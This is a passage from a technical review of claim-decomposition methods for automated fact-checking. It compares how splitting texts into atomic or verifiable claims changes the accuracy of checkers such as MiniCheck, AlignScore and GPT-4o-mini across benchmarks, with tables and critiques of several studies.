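| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.4% | 53.9% | 55.2% | 56.5% |
| ClaimDecomp | MiniCheck | 59.5% | 59.3% | 59.2% | 56.7% |
| ClaimDecomp | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4% | 59.4% | 58.2% | 58.1% |
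| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 54.5% |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |
| BingChat | AlignScore | 50.2% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 53.0% |
| BingChat | MiniCheck | 52.2% | 56.9% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| BingChat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6% | 54.2% | 55.9% | 49.6% |

FActScore's prompt, which produced the most claims, helped AlignScore on all four datasets and hurt the two stronger checkers in all seven of their tests. Hu, Long and Wang conclude that splitting generally helps weak checkers and tends to harm strong ones.

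The evidence that splitting harms strong checkers is better than the evidence that it helps weak ones. AlignScore's gain of 2.1 points on WiCE amounts to nine more correct verdicts out of 358 claims. The paper lists 382 claims, but its reported percentages imply 358. When Llama 3.1 8B split the claims with the same FActScore prompt, AlignScore lost 2.4 points on WiCE and gained on only two of the four datasets. The two largest losses remained, with MiniCheck falling to 70.9% on WiCE and GPT-4o-mini to 57.4% on FELM.

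Splitting made MiniCheck less accurate on WiCE, as expected when a checker gets more chances to raise a false alarm. With statements split using FActScore's prompt, MiniCheck flagged 220 of the 247 unsupported statements, up from 215, but it also wrongly flagged 52 of the 111 supported statements, up from 30.

### When F1 rises and accuracy does not

On FELM, FActScore's prompt raised MiniCheck's F1 from 48.1 to 67.5, while its balanced accuracy slipped from 56.8% to 56.3%. The reported F1 treats supported responses as the positive class. Working back from the percentages gives the counts behind it:

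| Checker | Text | Supported responses accepted (of 99) | Unsupported responses flagged (of 85) | F1, supported as positive | F1, unsupported as positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCheck | Unsplit | 38 | 64 | 48.1 | 61.0 |
| MiniCheck | Split | 80 | 27 | 67.5 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Unsplit | 78 | 44 | 71.6 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Split | 47 | 58 | 54.3 | 59.5 |

With splitting, MiniCheck accepted far more responses, both good and bad. Its recall of errors fell from 75% to 32%, and its F1 for finding errors fell by 20 points. A checker that accepted every response would score 70.0 on the reported measure, more than MiniCheck scored with any of the three prompts. The reported F1 therefore rose because MiniCheck became more lenient, while its ability to tell good responses from bad ones barely changed.

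GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, became stricter on the same claims. The difference between the two checkers was even larger on BingChat, where FActScore's prompt produced 58 claims per response. Of the 208 supported responses, MiniCheck accepted 48 before splitting and 181 after, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 174 before and 35 after.

The opposite shifts probably arise because the checkers use the search results differently. MiniCheck and AlignScore compare a claim with each search result separately and keep the highest score, so an unsplit response passes only if a single search result supports all of it. BingChat responses average 352 tokens (words or pieces of words), and AlignScore accepted just one of the 208 supported responses when it judged them whole. After splitting, a different search result can support each claim. GPT-4o-mini reads the search results together, so a whole response can pass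 even if its support is spread over several of them.

The harmonic mean also affects the two kinds of score differently. With 58 claims, if all the others score 0.95, one claim can fail the response only by scoring below about 0.02. GPT-4o-mini's scores come from the probability it gives to the word "supported" or "unsupported", and language models often put such probabilities very close to 0 or 1. One confident rejection could then fail the response, while a moderately low score from MiniCheck would have little effect on the mean. Hu, Long and Wang didn't test this explanation, which would require rerunning the comparison with other ways of combining the scores.

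### A model of the trade-off

Hu, Long and Wang describe splitting as a trade between easier judgments and additional errors. Let A(k) be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k, which they approximate by its length or its number of claims. The original text has complexity k_o and the smaller claims have an average complexity of k_d. Three kinds of error enter the model:

- e_r is the probability that the search for a single claim returns misleading evidence.
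- E_r is the accumulated search error over all the smaller claims.
- E_d is the error that the extractor introduces.

They combine the last two as 1 − E = (1 − E_d)(1 − E_r). The change in accuracy from splitting is then

gain = A(k_d)(1 − E) − A(k_o)(1 − e_r).

Suppose a text splits into three claims, with e_r = 5% and E_d = 3%. If the searches fail independently, E_r is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, and E is 17%. If a weak checker's accuracy is 60% on the whole text and 80% on the smaller claims, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 67%. If a strong checker's accuracy is 85% on the whole text and 90% on the smaller claims, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 81% to 75%, because its judgments improve too little to offset the extra errors.

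The model makes the argument clear, but it cannot predict when splitting will improve accuracy, because Hu, Long and Wang didn't measure E_r or E_d. In the model, search errors accumulate as the number of claims grows but the checker's own errors do not, even though a wrong verdict on one claim can change the verdict on the whole text. The model also covers only overall accuracy, so it cannot describe the shifts towards leniency or strictness seen on FELM.

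### Longer inputs, shorter inputs and a fixed number of claims

If the model is right, splitting should help more as texts get more complex. Hu, Long and Wang tested this by adding the preceding sentences from the same Wikipedia section to the start of each WiCE statement. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on the unsplit text fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting now improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points, depending on the prompt.

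This is weak support because the longer texts kept the labels of the original statements, although nobody had checked whether the evidence supports the added sentences. A checker that correctly rejected an unsupported added sentence would be marked wrong, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from bad labels.

The opposite test used short claims, which GPT-4o produced by dividing each annotated segment of the FELM responses in two. The claims took their labels from their segment's annotations. Splitting these short claims lowered MiniCheck's balanced accuracy with every prompt, by 1.0 to 3.1 points, whereas splitting the full responses had changed it by between −0.5 and +2.1 points.

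The most detailed test controlled the number of claims directly. Hu, Long and Wang combined between one and nine annotated sentences from BingChat responses to make 3,000 texts, and told GPT-4o to split each into an exact number of claims. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Sentences in the text | Unsplit | 3 claims | 6 claims | 9 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
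| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Single sentences scored best when left whole. For longer texts, scores rose and then fell as the number of claims increased, and the best score always occurred at or below one claim per sentence (for eight-sentence texts, nine claims tied with three). FActScore's prompt split text much more finely, producing about four claims from each WiCE statement.

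Scores are comparable only within a row, where the texts and labels stay the same. Across rows, the share of unsupported texts rises with text length, because one refuted sentence makes the whole text unsupported. If this F1 also takes supported texts as the positive class, some of the improvement within a row could again come from accepting more texts as supported.

### Giving each part its own evidence

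In the experiments so far, an automatic search or a fixed document supplied the evidence. Akhter and colleagues, in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, used the evidence that their annotators had highlighted in news articles. They asked Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, to judge Twitter rumours as true or false, leaving out rumours labelled unverified. Qwen3-14B received each rumour in one of three forms:

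- the whole rumour, with all the news evidence for it;
- its parts, each followed by the same full block of evidence ("repeated evidence");
- its parts, each followed only by the sentences highlighted for that part ("aligned evidence").

In the main comparison, every part also came with its correct label. Other runs removed the labels or replaced them with a model's predictions.

| What the checker read | Labels on the parts | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
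| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole rumour | None | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Parts, repeated evidence | Correct | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Parts, aligned evidence | Correct | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Parts, repeated evidence | None | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Parts, aligned evidence | None | 0.549 | 0.622 |

With aligned evidence and correct labels, splitting raised macro-F1 by 0.06 compared with checking the whole rumour, and it corrected about two errors for every new one it introduced. With repeated evidence, the gain was 0.02, which could be due to chance.

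The labels account for much of the larger gain. Without them, aligned evidence gave a lower macro-F1 than the unsplit rumour, although its balanced accuracy was slightly higher. A deployed system has neither the correct labels nor sentences chosen by a person, so 0.06 is closer to an upper limit than to an expected improvement. The score was modest even though the model had the correct label for every part, perhaps partly because the labels on whole rumours and on their parts sometimes conflict, as with the Germanwings rumour.

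Akhter and colleagues repeated the comparison on two datasets that had no labels or aligned evidence for the parts of each claim. On 163 complex claims from COVID-Fact, splitting with repeated evidence changed macro-F1 from 0.737 to 0.725, a difference that could be due to chance. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which supplies six to ten sources per claim, macro-F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688. Repeating all these sources after every part lengthens the prompt without identifying which passage belongs to which part.

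### Why a withheld verdict can do less damage

To see what happens without correct labels, Akhter and colleagues used labels predicted by two models, Qwen3-14B and a smaller graph neural network trained on links between tweets and news articles. Qwen was clearly better at labelling the parts, with a macro-F1 of 56.9 against 45.8. But with aligned evidence, the verdicts on whole rumours were nearly as good with the graph neural network's labels (0.584) as with Qwen's (0.596).

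The two models made different kinds of mistake. Qwen labelled 24% of the parts false, and only 28% of those labels were right. The graph network labelled 5% false, and 15% of those labels were right. In every 100 parts, Qwen therefore wrongly labelled about 17 false and the graph network about five. But the graph network labelled 35% of the parts "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen.

Wrongly labelling a part "false" gives the model that judges the whole rumour a definite reason to reject it, while "unverified" does not. With aligned evidence, the relevant sentences are next to the part, so the model can still use them to judge an "unverified" part. With repeated evidence, it would have to find those sentences in the full block, and macro-F1 fell to about 0.44 with either set of predicted labels.

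Akhter and colleagues conclude that abstaining protects the final verdict better than guessing. Their evidence is indirect, since the graph network, which abstained more, still finished slightly behind, and its results varied widely between runs. It would also be a poor choice for finding errors, because its abstentions left it identifying only 4% of the false parts, compared with 31% for Qwen. If unverifiable claims were counted as failures, those abstentions would also cause many false alarms.

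### The quality of the split

How a text is split can matter more than whether it is split. Hu, Long and Wang had a model review each split for errors such as omissions and needless fragments, and then rewrite it. With FActScore's prompt producing the original splits and GPT-4o-mini as the checker, this raised balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% on FELM and from 49.9% to 56.7% on BingChat. The reviewing model could also decide that a text needed no splitting, so part of the improvement may come from undoing splits.

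Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, compared atomic facts with a fixed set of questions: who, what, when, where, why and how. Their fixed-question method picks the questions that apply to a claim, looks for a passage that answers each one, and combines the answers into a verdict. Suppose the claim is that Tarnow founded the Warnow Herbarium in 1958. A passage about a prize she won that year could fill the "when" slot without supporting the claim. The table gives accuracy averaged over three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters:

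| Dataset | Evidence | Whole claim | Fixed questions | Fixed questions, then a check of the full claim | Atomic facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER (short encyclopedic claims) | One correct passage | 86.2% | 64.9% | 79.3% | 89.5% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | One correct passage | 71.1% | 65.4% | 70.0% | 73.2% |
| 5PILS | Several retrieved documents | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
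| DP | Several retrieved documents | 62.4% | 53.1% | 57.8% | 60.5% |

Checking claims with fixed questions was less accurate than checking them whole in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, by as much as 27.6 points. Checking the full claim afterwards recovered about half the lost accuracy in those ten. Checking atomic facts was more accurate than checking the whole claim in six combinations and less accurate in the other six, and the average difference was almost zero. Using atomic facts helped on the two datasets with one correct passage per claim and hurt on the two with several retrieved documents, which fits Akhter and colleagues' emphasis on evidence.

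Splitting also improved the cited evidence, which accuracy does not measure. Dey and Collomosse used an NLI model to measure how often the text cited for a "supported" verdict implied the claim. Atomic facts raised this share in all 12 combinations, in one case from 30% to 65%. A checker can reach the right verdict while citing a passage that is only on the same topic, which a person confirming the verdict would notice.

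*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) reports much larger gains in accuracy. Its system prompts Qwen3-8B to split a text into claims, then checks them for compound sentences, missing names or numbers, and duplicates, and repairs any problems it finds. A version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned for natural language inference (NLI) then judges the claims.

| Dataset | Unsplit | CREDENCE split | FActScore-style split |
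| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

The two large gains start from very low baselines. On SciFact, 124 of the 188 claims are false, so always answering "refute" would score 66%, well above the 54% the checker scored without splitting. On LIAR-PLUS, a set of political claims, the checker without splitting did about as well as a coin toss. On the other three datasets, the gain was between 0.2 and 2.1 points. Splitting may therefore have fixed a checker that was failing on whole claims, which is a much narrower result than a general gain of 26 points.

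With the same checker, the two splitting methods differed by 22 points on CovidFact. FActScore-style splitting also lowered the score on FEVER by 9 points in this experiment, although splitting into atomic facts raised it by 3 points in Dey and Collomosse's. Their prompt required every name, number, date and qualifier to appear in at least one fact, which may explain part of the difference.

Tran and colleagues also describe their combining rule in two incompatible ways, as a majority vote and as a rule that rejects a text if any claim is refuted. Their example is a false SciFact claim that a gene variant increases the production of one protein, alters another and causes a type of neuron to degenerate. The checker accepts the first two parts and refutes the third. A majority vote would accept the whole claim, so only the stricter rule gives the correct result.

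Researchers can also score a split without checking its claims against evidence. In *DecMetrics*, Huang adds up three measures, weighted equally by default: completeness (whether the claims together cover the original), correctness (the share of claims that the original implies) and the entropy measure of redundancy. Huang uses the sum as a reward for training an extractor.

Completeness and correctness cannot exceed 1, but the entropy of n unrelated claims is ln n, which has no upper limit. Three unrelated claims score 1.10 for entropy, while the unsplit text scores 0. With equal weights, that gain is larger than the loss from reducing completeness from 1 to 0, so the reward favours splitting even where Hu, Long and Wang found that a single sentence does best unsplit.

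### What could explain the conflicts

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Evidence for each part | How the verdicts combine | Effect of splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MiniCheck* | The same document | Strict rule | −3.3 to +1.2 points, no clear pattern |
| Hu, Long and Wang | A separate search | Harmonic mean | −8.9 to +5.2 points |
| Akhter and colleagues | Repeated, or chosen by people | A language model decides | Harmful to helpful, depending on evidence and labels |
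| Dey and Collomosse, atomic facts | One passage, or several documents | Strict rule | −7.4 to +6.4 points |
| Tran and colleagues, own split | Retrieved evidence | Described in two ways | +0.2 to +25.8 points |

Splitting a response can improve the search queries when each claim gets its own search, but not when every claim is checked against a fixed document. When Hu, Long and Wang split a long response, they improved the queries and shortened the claims at the same time, so their results don't show which change helped. An experiment could separate the two effects by searching with the small claims and then judging the original sentence against everything found.

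The strength of the checker explains the FELM result, where ChatGPT gained and GPT-4 lost, but not the *MiniCheck* result, where the checker with the lowest score on whole statements lost the most from splitting. How a checker has learned to handle long claims may matter more than its average score. AlignScore and the MiniCheck models can be close in accuracy on one benchmark and still respond differently to splitting, because only the MiniCheck models were trained on claims whose facts had to be checked one by one. A model that reasons before answering could also work through the parts of a claim by itself, which would make a separate extractor less useful.

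The combining rule also matters, because one doubtful claim makes a text fail under the strict rule but often not under the harmonic mean. *WiCE* used the harmonic mean, while *MiniCheck* used the strict rule with the same splitting prompt. Some of their disagreement could therefore come from the rule as well as from the different checkers.

The strongest checkers in these comparisons are GPT-4, from 2023, and small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025. If better checkers gain less from splitting, then splitting a single sentence would do little to make current models' verdicts more accurate. It would still help an editor who needs to find the faulty part of the sentence.

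## What a claim loses when it is taken out of its text

A reader relies on the surrounding text to know who "she" refers to, what caused an event and what happened first. When an extractor splits a text into separate claims, some of this information can disappear, and the checker then evaluates a claim that means something different from what the model wrote.

### Four kinds of splitting error

Hu, Long and Wang examined cases in which a checker judged a whole text correctly but misjudged it after it was split into claims. They sorted the extractor's errors into four kinds: omission (of content or of the links between statements), ambiguity, over-splitting and altered meaning.

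| Error | Original text | Claims after splitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omitted content | Other countries have proved that the US drug regulator was wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine for COVID | "Other countries have proved something"; the regulator withdrew approval |
| Omitted link | Because of Imran Khan's criticism of Macron's comments on Islam, France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 | France cancelled 183 visas; France deported 118 people |
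| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882 | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" |
| Over-splitting | A chatbot's disclaimer, then the problems of the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet | "I am an AI language model"; the jet's problems include delays; they include budget constraints |
| Altered meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the IMF | Marcos did not found the World Bank; Rizal did not found the World Bank; and so on |

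Omissions tend to hide errors. A checker could correctly accept both claims in the second row even if Khan's criticism had nothing to do with the visas. In the last row, the extractor corrected the falsehood while splitting the sentence, so a checker would accept every claim even though the original sentence was entirely false.

An ambiguous claim can be wrongly accepted or wrongly flagged, because "the bacterium" might match evidence about a different bacterium or match nothing. Splitting a text too finely adds trivially true claims, which raise factual precision and give the checker more true claims to flag by mistake.

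The categories overlap. One extractor split the statement that North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean into three claims, one per continent. Hu, Long and Wang count this as both over-splitting and altered meaning, since no single continent surrounds the ocean.

GPT-4o then labeled the errors made with two splitting prompts. FActScore's prompt, designed to produce the smallest possible facts, over-split far more often, while VeriScore's, designed to extract only verifiable claims, more often left out context. For example, VeriScore's prompt dropped the sentence in the Su-57 text about what the jet's success would depend on. FActScore's prompt kept that sentence but produced fragments such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations." These comparisons are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels matched human judgment on only 83% of 100 sampled splits.

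### Telling the extractor about its errors

If these errors are what makes splitting harmful, correcting them should help. In the review-and-rewrite experiment described earlier, Hu, Long and Wang gave the reviewing model definitions of these errors and some worked examples. The table gives the balanced accuracy of GPT-4o-mini as the checker:

| Dataset | Unsplit | FActScore prompt | Corrected | VeriScore prompt | Corrected |
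| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClaimDecomp | 58.4% | 58.1% | 58.6% | 59.4% | 59.9% |
| FELM | 65.3% | 57.9% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| BingChat | 54.6% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 54.2% | 55.2% |

Correcting the splits raised scores in all six comparisons, but the gain exceeded one point only where FActScore's prompt had split long responses. The corrected splits also scored higher than the unsplit text each time, by 0.2 to 3.0 points.

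With FActScore's original splits, the checker accepted about one in six of BingChat's 208 supported responses. After correction it accepted 174, the same number as with no splitting. It flagged 56 of the 188 unsupported responses after correction, compared with 157 before and 48 with no splitting. Correction therefore removed many false alarms, but it also made the checker miss most of the errors it had caught before. The trade-off was much better on FELM. There, correction raised the number of supported responses accepted from 47 to 72 of 99, while the number of unsupported responses flagged fell only from 58 to 52 of 85.

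In both cases, the verdicts on the corrected splits were much like those on the unsplit text, perhaps because the reviewing model left some texts unsplit. The paper doesn't report how often it did so.

Some corrections can make factual precision count one error twice. In the visa example, the corrected claims are that France cancelled the visas because of Khan's criticism and that it deported 118 people because of Khan's criticism. Repeating the cause preserves the link, but if the cause is wrong, both claims are false.

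### Making a claim stand alone

Rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning outside the original text is called decontextualization. The simplest form is replacing a pronoun with a name, but this isn't always enough. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim names only "Ann Jansson", evidence about someone else with that name could appear to confirm it.

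Adding more detail creates the opposite problem. A claim that also includes Jansson's nationality, profession, date of birth and club identifies her beyond doubt, but a document can support the whole claim only if it gives all those details. Gunjal and Durrett therefore set two criteria:

- Decontextuality: read alone, the claim must mean what it meant in the response, with every person and event uniquely identified.
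- Minimality: among the rewrites that achieve this, the best is the one that the largest number of documents fully support.

A claim that meets both criteria is called a molecular fact. To produce one, GPT-4 Turbo first identifies the claim's main subject and judges, based on its training, whether others share the same name. If so, it chooses a distinguishing feature, such as profession or year of birth, and then rewrites the claim using the response as context.

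Gunjal and Durrett first measured how often added context makes a claim fail. They took facts from ChatGPT answers and added context to them with two existing kinds of prompt, SAFE's cautious one and a simpler one. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the compilation album *Blackpink in Your Area*. A model then wrote an article that confirmed the release date but didn't mention that the album was a compilation, so the article supported the original fact but not the full rewrite. Across all the rewritten claims, the checker accepted the original fact but rejected the rewrite in 3.9% of cases with SAFE's prompt and 13.4% with the simpler one.

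Gunjal and Durrett judged by hand that some of the added context was necessary, which left 1.7% and 9.6% with needless additions. At 9.6%, a biography of 30 facts would produce about three false alarms. Real evidence should cause fewer, because the added detail was deliberately left out of these articles.

The second test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's Wikipedia page.

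| Form of the claim | Supported claims judged correctly | Unsupported claims judged correctly | All claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic fact | 77.5% | 22.4% | 68.7% |
| Simple rewrite | 84.3% | 33.6% | 76.2% |
| SAFE's rewrite | 81.3% | 31.9% | 73.4% |
| Molecular fact | 81.5% | 38.8% | 74.7% |

Every kind of rewriting helped. The simple rewrite scored best overall because about 84% of the claims were supported. Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, but there were only about 116 of these, and the lead over the simple rewrite was six claims. Even with molecular facts, the checker missed about three in five errors.

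In a sample of 25 claims per method, 52% of the molecular facts were both clear and minimal, compared with 24% of SAFE's rewrites and 16% of the simple rewrites. SAFE's rewrites added little to the claims, but 76% of them were ambiguous.

### Judging a claim beside its context

A claim rewritten to restore its context contains several facts, so it may not be clear which one the checker should judge. In an example from *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The short claim is true of Tarantino, but the rewrite is false. The DnDScore method gives the checker both versions and has it judge only the short claim, using the longer one as context.

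The same biographies, written by twelve models, received different factual precision scores depending on the method. Precision was 35.9% with short claims alone, 47.7% with the rewritten claims and 51.6% with DnDScore. Rewriting each sentence before splitting it gave 61.5%, partly because this repeats essential context, such as the person's profession, across many claims.

Rewriting changed the checker's verdict from false to true on 16% of the claims and from true to false on about 3%. In nearly half of the newly accepted claims, a name had replaced a pronoun, which suggests that many of the earlier rejections were false alarms. Added context can also expose an error. The checker accepted "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" but rejected the claim once the rewrite named the sitcom, *The Matt Payne Show*.

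The context added when a claim is rewritten can also be wrong. One rewrite gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera the legal name of a different wrestler, so the checker rejected the true statement that he began a wrestling career. DnDScore accepted that statement. Another rewrite took the claim that Prince Daniel belongs to the Swedish royal family and added that he is a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. The checker accepted the longer claim, although Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law.

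Compared with checking the short claims alone, DnDScore changed 16.5% of verdicts from false to true and 0.5% from true to false. A more lenient checker would produce a similar pattern. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze did not compare the verdicts with human labels, so their results show that context changes the score, but not which score is most accurate.

### Extracting only what can be checked

FActScore and SAFE try to check everything in a response, including opinions and truisms. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE's extractor returned claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". The extractor also produced four overlapping claims from one sentence about a museum on Saint Helena, the first of which was "Longwood House is a place".

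VeriScore extracts verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time, place or relation needed to identify it. The extractor reads one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. It skips advice, fiction and subjective opinion.

Three raters compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 items and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments. The instructions favoured VeriScore's approach because raters had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. The comparison also left out SAFE's final step, which removes irrelevant claims.

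Keeping the necessary details makes some claims long. Claims from GPT-4's answers to everyday "explain this" questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims from biographies. Some cannot be split without losing part of their meaning. One answer includes the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory solidified the reputation.

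Search results are often inconclusive for claims like this. When annotators compared 320 of VeriScore's claims with Google results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure of factuality, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### How to grade an extractor

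These problems suggest measuring whether the claims are faithful to the text, cover all its checkable content, leave out what can't be checked, and make sense on their own. Some researchers add atomicity, which means that no claim can be split further.

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) combine faithfulness, coverage and atomicity in DecompScore, the average number of extracted claims per biography that the original sentences support. Using biographies written by twelve models, they compared existing prompts with one whose examples follow Bertrand Russell's idea of atomic facts, in which each claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things. The new prompt scored 42.3, compared with about 32 for FActScore's prompt and 20.0 for WiCE's.

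A higher DecompScore isn't necessarily better for a checker. The score has no upper limit, and repeating a faithful claim in different words raises it. Splitting claims finely also raises it, even though fine splitting lowered the accuracy of stronger checkers in experiments by Hu, Long and Wang.

The study also tested whether extracted claims were faithful, meaning that the original sentence supported them. One method built claims from a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and only 86% of its claims were faithful. It turned "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". When the researchers removed unfaithful claims, factual precision rose in 80 of 84 comparisons. Such claims therefore often cause false alarms, since a reference is unlikely to support them. Filtering them out requires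 only one extra check per claim against the source sentence.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, leave atomicity out because splitting a claim has no clear stopping point. A claim that California and New York banned plastic bags splits into one claim per state, but one could keep splitting to get "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists".

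They also introduce an extractor called Claimify, which works on one sentence at a time:

1. It removes content that nobody could verify.
2. It looks for ambiguity and resolves it only if readers would probably agree on the meaning. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence.
3. It splits what remains into claims and puts any context it has inferred in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

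Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extractors, including DnD from the DnDScore paper, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. To measure coverage, they had a model divide each sentence into small pieces of information and label each one verifiable or unverifiable. To test whether claims could stand alone, they had a model write a version of each claim with as much context as possible, then searched for evidence for both versions and compared the verdicts.

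| Extractor | Claims faithful to the text | Verifiable content covered | Unverifiable content left out | No harm from missing context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Low coverage leads to missed errors because the checker can't check content that the extractor leaves out. If a checker catches 80% of the false claims it receives, and an extractor misses true and false content equally often, the system would catch 45% of the errors with VeriScore's extractor, 70% with Claimify and 74% with DnD. VeriScore's extractor misses much of this content because it skips whole sentences, finding no claim in about a third of the sentences that people said contained one.

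DnD and SAFE, by contrast, include most of the unverifiable content, which a checker may flag merely because no evidence exists. This and DnD's lower faithfulness would cause extra false alarms.

The last column varies little, but missing context changed the verdicts on some claims. With Google as the search engine, about 7% of claims passed as written but failed with full context, so leaving the context out could hide an error. About another 5% failed as written but passed with full context. For example, suppose John Smith, a podcast guest, supports government regulation of electric cars but opposes regulation of AI. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", it may fail because of his view on AI.

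Adding context sometimes made the search worse. In about 6% of cases, the search for the fuller claim found no adequate support, while the search for the shorter claim found evidence that supported both versions.

Metropolitansky and Larson were testing their own system, Claimify, and GPT-4o produced all the claims and made most of the judgments. When they checked its work by hand, they mostly agreed with it, including on 97% of the coverage labels they reviewed. This makes Claimify's balance between coverage and restraint credible for this kind of text, but they did not test whether it leads to final verdicts that match human labels more often.

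### Every claim true, the whole false

An extractor can meet all these criteria for each claim and still lose an error in how the claims fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley by a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The biography combines the birth year of a swimmer, 1936, with the death year of an American football figure of the same name, 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim for one Hanley or the other, so the biography has a FActScore of 100%, although the man it describes never existed.

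Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share and gave models five retrieved passages about each name. To score the resulting biographies, they modified FActScore as follows:

1. Put claims in the same group if a reader would think they concern the same person.
2. Find the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
3. Check every claim in the group against that page alone.

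Annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies per model. An automatic version of the new score used GPT-3.5 to group the claims and ChatGPT to check them.

| Model | FActScore, people | Modified score, people | Modified score, automatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 86.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 88.5% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on the modified score. Llama copied more accurately from the passages, while Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate. The automatic version of the modified score ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did, and its scores for individual biographies had a correlation of 0.75 with the annotators' scores. But it rated Llama's biographies 8 points too high, so it missed many of the mixed-up facts.

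Chiang and Lee chose only ambiguous names, and the models are from 2023, so these percentages don't show how common the problem is in ordinary biographies. The method also needs a reference that keeps each person's information separate, as Wikipedia does but web search results often don't.

Merging can also introduce errors without any shared names. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a system that split biographies into claims and had Llama 3 combine claims into new text. The new text would have been 100% factual if both steps had been faithful, but it was 94.4% factual for one source model and 92.7% for another. In a sample of 20 texts with errors, merging had caused five of them.

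### True events in the wrong order

A story can also mislead by telling true events in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she then goes out with John. A retelling that puts the outing first makes it seem to have provoked the violence, although every event took place.

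Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story one event at a time, treating each as the next thing to happen. The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order:

shuffling = pairs in the wrong order / (n(n − 1) / 2),

where n is the number of events. With ten events there are 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives 1/45, or 2%. The easiest false stories have 80% to 90% of pairs reversed, and the hardest only 5% to 15%.

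Zheng and colleagues gave checkers the source document and measured how well their scores separated true summaries from false ones, using AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5:

| Checker | Unit | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic fact | 0.505 |
| SummaC, simple version | Sentence | 0.516 |
| SummaC, trained version | Sentence | 0.559 |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 0.566 |
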